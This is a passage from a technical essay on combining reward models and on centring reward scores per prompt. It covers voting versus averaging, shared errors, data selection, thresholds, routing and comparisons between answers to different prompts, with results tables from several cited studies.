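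Voting doesn't require calibration. *BalancedDPO* (2025) lets several image reward models vote on which of two images is better, then trains an image generator on the majority's choices. *EvoLM* (2026) used the combined judgements of five small language models as a training signal. Majority voting led to a score of 42.7% on RewardBench 2, compared with 37.9% for averaging the models' scores. The paper attributes the gap to differences in calibration, which is plausible, but averaging was slightly ahead in three of the six categories, and much of voting's overall lead came from the category that tests ties. The experiment also didn't test averaging after calibration.

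Voting counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. When a developer adds up ranks, the result can also depend on answers that no model ranks first. In the example, the two models' votes cancel. Suppose there is also a third answer, which A scores 4.5 and B scores −1. If each model gives two points to its top answer and one to the next, answer 1 gets three points and answer 2 gets two. If the third answer instead scored 3 under A and 1 under B, answer 2 would win by the same margin.

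Adding ranks this way is called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies it to human raters and argues that it favours compromises nobody strongly objects to over answers that divide opinion. That may be desirable when people have different values. But if the models disagree because one has detected a serious mistake that the others missed, a developer would want that model's large gap to count.

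### What the two studies from 2023 found

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the true reward. They trained five much smaller models on its preferences. In some experiments, they first reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 answers, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final true reward over a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell as $n$ grew when they used the mean, but not when they used either of the other two rules.

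Even so, the three rules performed similarly in that experiment. With noisy labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, the answers they chose beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalty. The penalty helped more with PPO. For reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, its win rate was 63.1%, compared with 56.2% for the mean. With either conservative rule, a small KL penalty was enough to keep the true reward from falling. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which limited the improvement.

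Coste and colleagues do not mention giving the models a common zero for each prompt. Their models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, differing only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. Each model's constant for a prompt may therefore have stayed close to the others', but the loss did not require this.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and drew a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. The table shows results for the smallest reward models, after RLHF on a dialogue task with the mean of the ensemble's rewards. A larger reward model scored the outputs.

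| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty got weaker, the score collapsed for the single model and for the ensemble with a shared pretrained network, but fell much less for the ensemble with different pretraining seeds. The differences were smaller with larger reward models. When the task was to choose the best of 64 summaries, the win rate over the starting model was 90.0% with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single model.

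The rule for combining the reward models mattered less than which models were combined. With different pretraining seeds, the mean scored 90.0%, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. Conservative rules did slightly better with the smallest models on this task. All the preference-trained models used the centring term, so the experiments don't show how the minimum or the median would have done without it.

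### Mistakes that every model shares

None of the rules helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model on an ensemble, about half its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long. The reward models all gave these changes higher scores, so a penalty on disagreement could not discourage them.

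Afrin and Shihab describe the effect of shared errors with a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of $J$ models have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. With $\rho = 0.5$, five models are worth 1.7 and no number of models is worth more than two. In one of their tests, four models were worth about 1.5.

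They also had five reward models choose from 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Using all five models instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on average, but no other rule for combining the scores was distinguishable from the mean. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, so this is limited evidence about current systems, though it agrees with the small differences between rules found in 2023.

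Using different pretrained networks is still the most promising way to make the reward models differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. The Llama-based models favoured words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and relationships, and the difference persisted through long training. Averaging the two would reduce each family's influence, but it would compromise between their values as much as it would correct their errors.

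Ensembles that use less compute lose some of this variety. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that share one network and train only separate output layers or small sets of extra weights, and others that average the models' weights instead of their scores. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean score, so differences in their constants do no harm.

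Agreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer needs outside evidence to detect such an error, such as a program that checks answers. They used such a check to calculate an upper limit on the ensemble's error, but with 80 test problems the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

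## Comparing scores between prompts when selecting training data

Centring removes the constant that a reward model adds to every score for a prompt, which is harmless when developers only compare answers to that prompt. But developers sometimes use a reward model to compare answers to different prompts. They may score a large pool of answers and keep the best 30% as training data, or flag any answer that scores below a fixed number. A company that runs several language models may want to predict which one will answer a prompt best.

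Suppose a developer has two explanations of why the sky is blue and two poems, and wants to keep two of the four answers. People rated the explanations 4 and 3 for helpfulness and the poems 2 and 1.

| Reward model | Explanations | Poems | Answers kept | Mean rating of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | both explanations | 3.5 |
| Second | 3, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 | the better one of each | 3.0 |
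| Third | 3, 2 | 6, 5 | both poems | 1.5 |
| Any of the three, centred | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | the better one of each | 3.0 |

All three models fit comparisons within prompts equally well, so a benchmark made of such comparisons can't distinguish them. Centring protects the developer from the third model, but it also removes the real difference in quality between the explanations and the poems, so the developer can no longer do as well as they could with the first model. Whether centring is a good idea here depends on which of these models real networks resemble.

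### Keeping the best 30 percent

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this on existing reward models. They pooled the answers to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged those answers' quality labels, which came from people or a checking program rather than the reward model. They separately reported how well each model ranked answers to the same prompt.

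The main dataset is HelpSteer, in which one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The experiment used 378 prompts with four answers each, so selecting 30% of the answers gives 454. A random selection has a mean rating of 2.83, and the 454 highest-rated answers have a mean of 3.73. Selecting with each of six open reward models, which have seven to eight billion parameters, gave means between 3.20 and 3.33.

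The researchers then sampled twelve more answers to each prompt from two small language models and subtracted the mean score of these reference answers from the scores of the original four. This didn't change the ranking of answers within any prompt, but the selected answers got worse for all six models. They repeated the test on summaries of 500 news articles, measuring the share of key facts in each summary. They also repeated it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.

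| Reward model | Learned from | Helpfulness with raw scores | Change after centring | Change in share of facts | Change in share following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu 3 | pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | +0.003 | −0.059 |
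| URM | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | −0.009 | −0.107 |

The changes for Tulu 3 and ArmoRM on summaries could be due to chance, but the other sixteen are clearly below zero. On IFEval, all six answers passed the check for 218 prompts, and all six failed for 54. After centring, typical answers to both kinds of prompt score about zero, so the developer can no longer tell from the scores which prompts to avoid.

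The loss in mean rating equals the share of answers that centring replaced times the drop in mean rating from the old answers to the new ones. For Skywork V2, centring replaced half of the 454 answers. The answers it removed had a mean rating of 3.31 and the ones it added had a mean of 2.65, so the overall mean changed by 0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. For every model, centring selected fewer answers from the prompts whose answers were rated highest and more from the prompts whose answers were rated lowest.

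Centring lowered helpfulness at every share kept from 10% to 70%, not just at 30%. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted only a fraction of the reference mean, the best fraction on half the prompts was zero in all but one case, where it was one tenth. The source of the reference answers does matter. With six reference answers per prompt from a third small model, the losses were smaller, and DPA's loss could have been due to chance. Centring also worsened the answers selected using ratings from two closed language models, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

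A developer may still have a good reason to centre, because selecting for the highest mean rating favours prompts that are easy to answer well. In the example, selecting with the first model keeps no poems, so the resulting training set is a poor one for teaching a language model to write better poems, whatever its mean rating.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not find that the better-rated selection produced a better language model. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the 30% of a pool selected by raw scores, and separately on the 30% selected by centred scores. The two sets shared a little under half of their data. Both tuned models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untuned model, and neither of two judge models preferred one tuned model to the other. But the test was too weak to show that the two selections are equally good for training. In one version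 of the experiment, the judges' verdicts stayed the same on at most 27% of prompts when the answers swapped places.

### Training towards each prompt's mean rating

If developers have ratings, they can train the prompt's mean score directly. Let $e_j$ be the score of answer $j$ minus its rating. For a prompt with $n$ answers, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}.$$

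Suppose four answers have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2 and scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every error is −2. The first part, which depends only on the gaps between answers, is 0. The second part is 4, and reducing it raises all four scores together.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. One used both parts, one used only the first, and one used both but with the prompts' mean ratings shuffled, so that each prompt's scores moved towards some other prompt's mean. The table gives averages over five training runs, measured on 1,123 new prompts.

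| Version | Helpfulness, 1.7B model | Pairs ranked correctly | Helpfulness, 0.6B model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled means | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| No means | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

At both model sizes, the version without means ranked answers to the same prompt best, but it selected worse answers than the version with correct means in every pair of matched runs. With the larger model, the correct means increased the gain over random selection by about a third. The shuffled version also added a second term to the loss but did not help, so the improvement comes from the right targets.

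The researchers also trained the versions on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and tested them on HelpSteer. The version with correct means again selected the best answers, with a mean rating of 3.22 for the larger model, against 3.04 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. This comparison isolates the effect of correct means less well, because that version also ranked answers within prompts slightly better. The weights of two versions were also lost, and the retrained copies ordered 15% to 19% of pairs differently.

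Testing reward models on pooled selection helps less when a developer only has to choose among existing models. Choosing a reward model by the quality of the set it selected, instead of by its within-prompt accuracy, improved the selection by 0.04 points. The improvement disappeared when the researchers dropped the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating.

### Fixed thresholds

An alarm needs more than a good ranking of the pool, because its threshold has to work on new prompts too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the HelpSteer prompts to set a threshold that accepted 30% of the answers. On the other half, it accepted 26% to 35%, depending on the reward model. On HelpSteer2, which has different prompts and answers, the same threshold accepted 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

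More answers may have passed because the answers in HelpSteer2 are better, so the share of bad answers among those accepted is more informative. When the threshold was chosen to limit that share, the share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. This is encouraging for a rough filter, but an operator who depends on the alarm would still need to check it against labels from the new source.

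*InfAlign* (2024) shows how much the meaning of a score can vary between prompts. It compares the scores of 100 answers to each of ten prompts with their ranks among the 100. For most prompts, the score was a poor guide to the rank, and the size of the mismatch depended on the prompt. If a developer replaced each score with its rank, a threshold would accept the same share of answers to every prompt. But like centring, this would treat the best answer to a prompt as excellent even when every model fails that prompt.

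### Why the constant carries information

Pairwise comparisons do not determine the constant for each prompt, but removing it made the selection worse, even for the three models trained on pairs. A prompt's mean score is the average quality of its answers plus an arbitrary constant. The results above imply that this constant is too small, or too regular, to hide the differences in quality.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that these mean scores can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models and scored them with three reward models trained on pairs. They then predicted the mean score on new prompts with a linear formula, using only an embedding of the prompt, which is a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises its content. The formula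 explained 46% to 59% of the variation for one reward model and 22% to 45% for the other two. Within a single category such as mathematics, it often did much worse, and in some cases it explained nothing.

Mean scores can be predictable without being useful. If a reward model added one point for every ten words in the prompt, its mean scores would be easy to predict but would not measure quality. The selection experiments are better evidence of usefulness. In one, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected whole prompts using only the prompt-level part of the score, ignoring differences between each prompt's four answers. The selected answers had mean ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, well above the 2.83 for a random selection.

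Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference data usually contain many prompts with only a few answers each, so a network may generalise best by using a single scale for all prompts. Some answers, such as refusals, may also lose their comparisons whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts something in common.

A simple case shows how the first explanation could work. Suppose a reward model uses only two features, the number of factual errors in an answer and whether its topic is physics. Answers to the same prompt differ in their number of errors, so the model learns a penalty for each error, which then applies to every prompt. But answers to the same prompt share a topic, so the topic feature cancels when their rewards are subtracted, and training never corrects its weight. If the model then scores a physics explanation and a poem on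 another topic, the difference between the scores accounts for errors correctly but also includes an arbitrary amount for topic.

The training experiments support this account. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on HelpSteer2 pairs without means, the loss depended only on the gaps within each pair, so nothing in it rewarded a meaningful constant. Centring this version's scores still lowered the mean rating of the selected answers by 0.16 points, about as much as for the version with correct means. Centring lowered the mean rating by only 0.07 points for the version with shuffled means, whose training had scrambled the constants.

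A second possible source is absolute ratings, which ArmoRM, URM and DPA were trained on. Their selections averaged 3.31, slightly better than the 3.24 of the three models that learned from pairs. However, the documentation of ArmoRM and DPA lists HelpSteer among their training data, so part of the lead may come from familiarity with that data. Ratings also can't explain the result for Tulu 3, which learned from pairs and whose documentation lists neither HelpSteer nor HelpSteer2. Generalisation by the network therefore looks like the main explanation, with ratings adding to it.

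Mean scores seem to be useful because the reward models read each answer together with its prompt, rather than just recognising polished writing. Across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between mean scores and mean human ratings was 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction reduced it to between −0.03 and 0.15.

The scores also still contain an arbitrary part that varies by prompt. On HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly differ between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores lies between prompts. Most of the released reward models that the researchers tested also gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts, although people rated those answers about the same. A developer who pools scores across prompts is therefore relying partly on real quality and partly on differences unrelated to it, and the balance can change with the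 data.

### Sending each prompt to the best language model

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing. For each language model $i$, they fitted a formula that predicts its mean reward on prompt $x$, and they sent the prompt to the model with the highest

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x) - \lambda\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of running the model and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. This looks like a use that needs comparable scores, but the choice is always between models answering the same prompt. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt raises the mean reward of all five models by 10.

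The constants also don't affect routing through the fitted formulas. The researchers fitted these formulas by ridge regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training targets. If the prompts, embeddings and penalty are the same for every language model, the weights are the same too. Changing the constants then changes all the predictions for a new prompt by the same amount, so the prompt goes to the same model as before. For two of the three reward models, routing this way gave a better balance of reward and cost than always using the best model for the prompt's category. This result doesn't show whether the constants are meaningful.

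Zooter, an earlier router, learns to predict which model will win on a prompt by training on the differences between the models' rewards, so its training targets don't contain the constant shared by all rewards on that prompt. It did about as well.

Another kind of router does depend on the constant. It sends each prompt to a cheap model first and uses a more expensive one only if the answer scores below a threshold. If a reward model gives all poems 5 extra points, the router will accept poor poems from the cheap model and use the expensive one to replace explanations that were already good.

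### Comparisons that link different prompts

The most direct way to determine the constants is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. Each comparison connects two clusters in the graph of compared answers. With 30,000 prompts, 29,999 well-chosen and precisely measured comparisons would leave one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. A network that generalises between prompts should need fewer. For example, a dataset of poems and programs might need only enough comparisons to place the two kinds of writing on one scale.

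Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend comparing answers across prompts for a different reason. Two answers from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes them hard to rank. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so raters should make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

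Suppose the rewards of answers to each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' average rewards do too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters then pick the better answer in about 73% of pairs from the same prompt and 78% of pairs from different prompts. This assumes that a given reward gap affects their choices equally in both kinds of pair. If raters responded only half as strongly to a given gap when comparing answers to different prompts, such as a poem and an explanation, they would pick the better answer in about 67% of those pairs, less often than in pairs from the same prompt.

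In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 mixed pairs were better at picking the best of 500 answers than models trained on 40,000 ordinary pairs. Mixing prompts helped most when the two answers in each ordinary pair were close in quality. It made little difference when the researchers instead paired the best and worst of ten answers to a prompt.

These results don't show whether mixed pairs determine the constant, because choosing the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on it. The labels also came from an existing reward model, with simulated mistakes, rather than from people. That model gives every answer a single number, so its judgements are necessarily consistent between prompts, even if its own constants are arbitrary.

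### Ratings and signs of satisfaction

Training on absolute ratings fixes the constant for each prompt, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt increases the error. But the constant then includes the habits of whoever rated the prompt. If a generous annotator rates the poems and a strict one rates the explanations, the reward model learns to score poems higher.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) labelled chatbot answers using the user's next message instead of hiring annotators. They had a language model sort these messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no view, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After dropping the unclear cases and searching for subtler signs of approval, they had 186,000 labelled answers at four levels.

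The reward model estimates the probability that an answer exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If answers to two different prompts both score 2.6, they should have left their users about equally satisfied on average.

To test this, Peng and colleagues took 948 answers from other conversations and measured how often an answer with positive feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback, usually to a different prompt. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on pairs, but the test favoured it because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as its training labels. On HelpSteer, where annotators provided the labels, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the examples WildReward selected had a mean rating of 3.24, which was within the range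 of the six other models and no better than the Skywork models, which learned from pairs.

Users also complain about correct answers. They may respond angrily when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the refusal can be mislabelled as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the data. These few labels had been enough to lower the scores of refusals in general. The smaller version of their model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases with the correction, but only 28.5% without it.

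### Whether people can compare answers to different prompts

All of these remedies assume that people have a common scale for answers to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that comparisons between prompts make sense if people judge by one underlying reward. For instance, changing a single word in a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which answers are helpful. The paper concedes that the reward may change abruptly between less similar prompts, in which case a network would learn little from such comparisons.

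The two HelpSteer datasets suggest that the common scale is easily lost. Both contain helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, but differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in the first dataset's ratings and almost none in the second's. Annotators rated each answer independently in the first dataset. In the second, they rated the answers to a prompt one after another, which may have led them to rate each answer relative to the other. The datasets also differ in their answers and annotators, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these causes.

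A developer could use a small number of real judgements to test whether people are consistent, which Sun and colleagues' simulated labels can't show. Suppose raters prefer the better explanation to the worse one 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1, and split evenly between the better explanation and a certain poem. If they use one scale, about 27% should prefer the worse explanation to the poem. A very different percentage would mean that no single reward describes both kinds of comparison.

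Passing this test would not show which scale the raters use. They might judge how much an answer helped its user or only how good it is as a response to its prompt, and the two scales lead to different constants. A developer filtering training data might want ratings of how well each answer responds to its prompt, while an operator setting an alarm might want ratings of how much it helped the user, so the instructions to raters have to specify which to judge.
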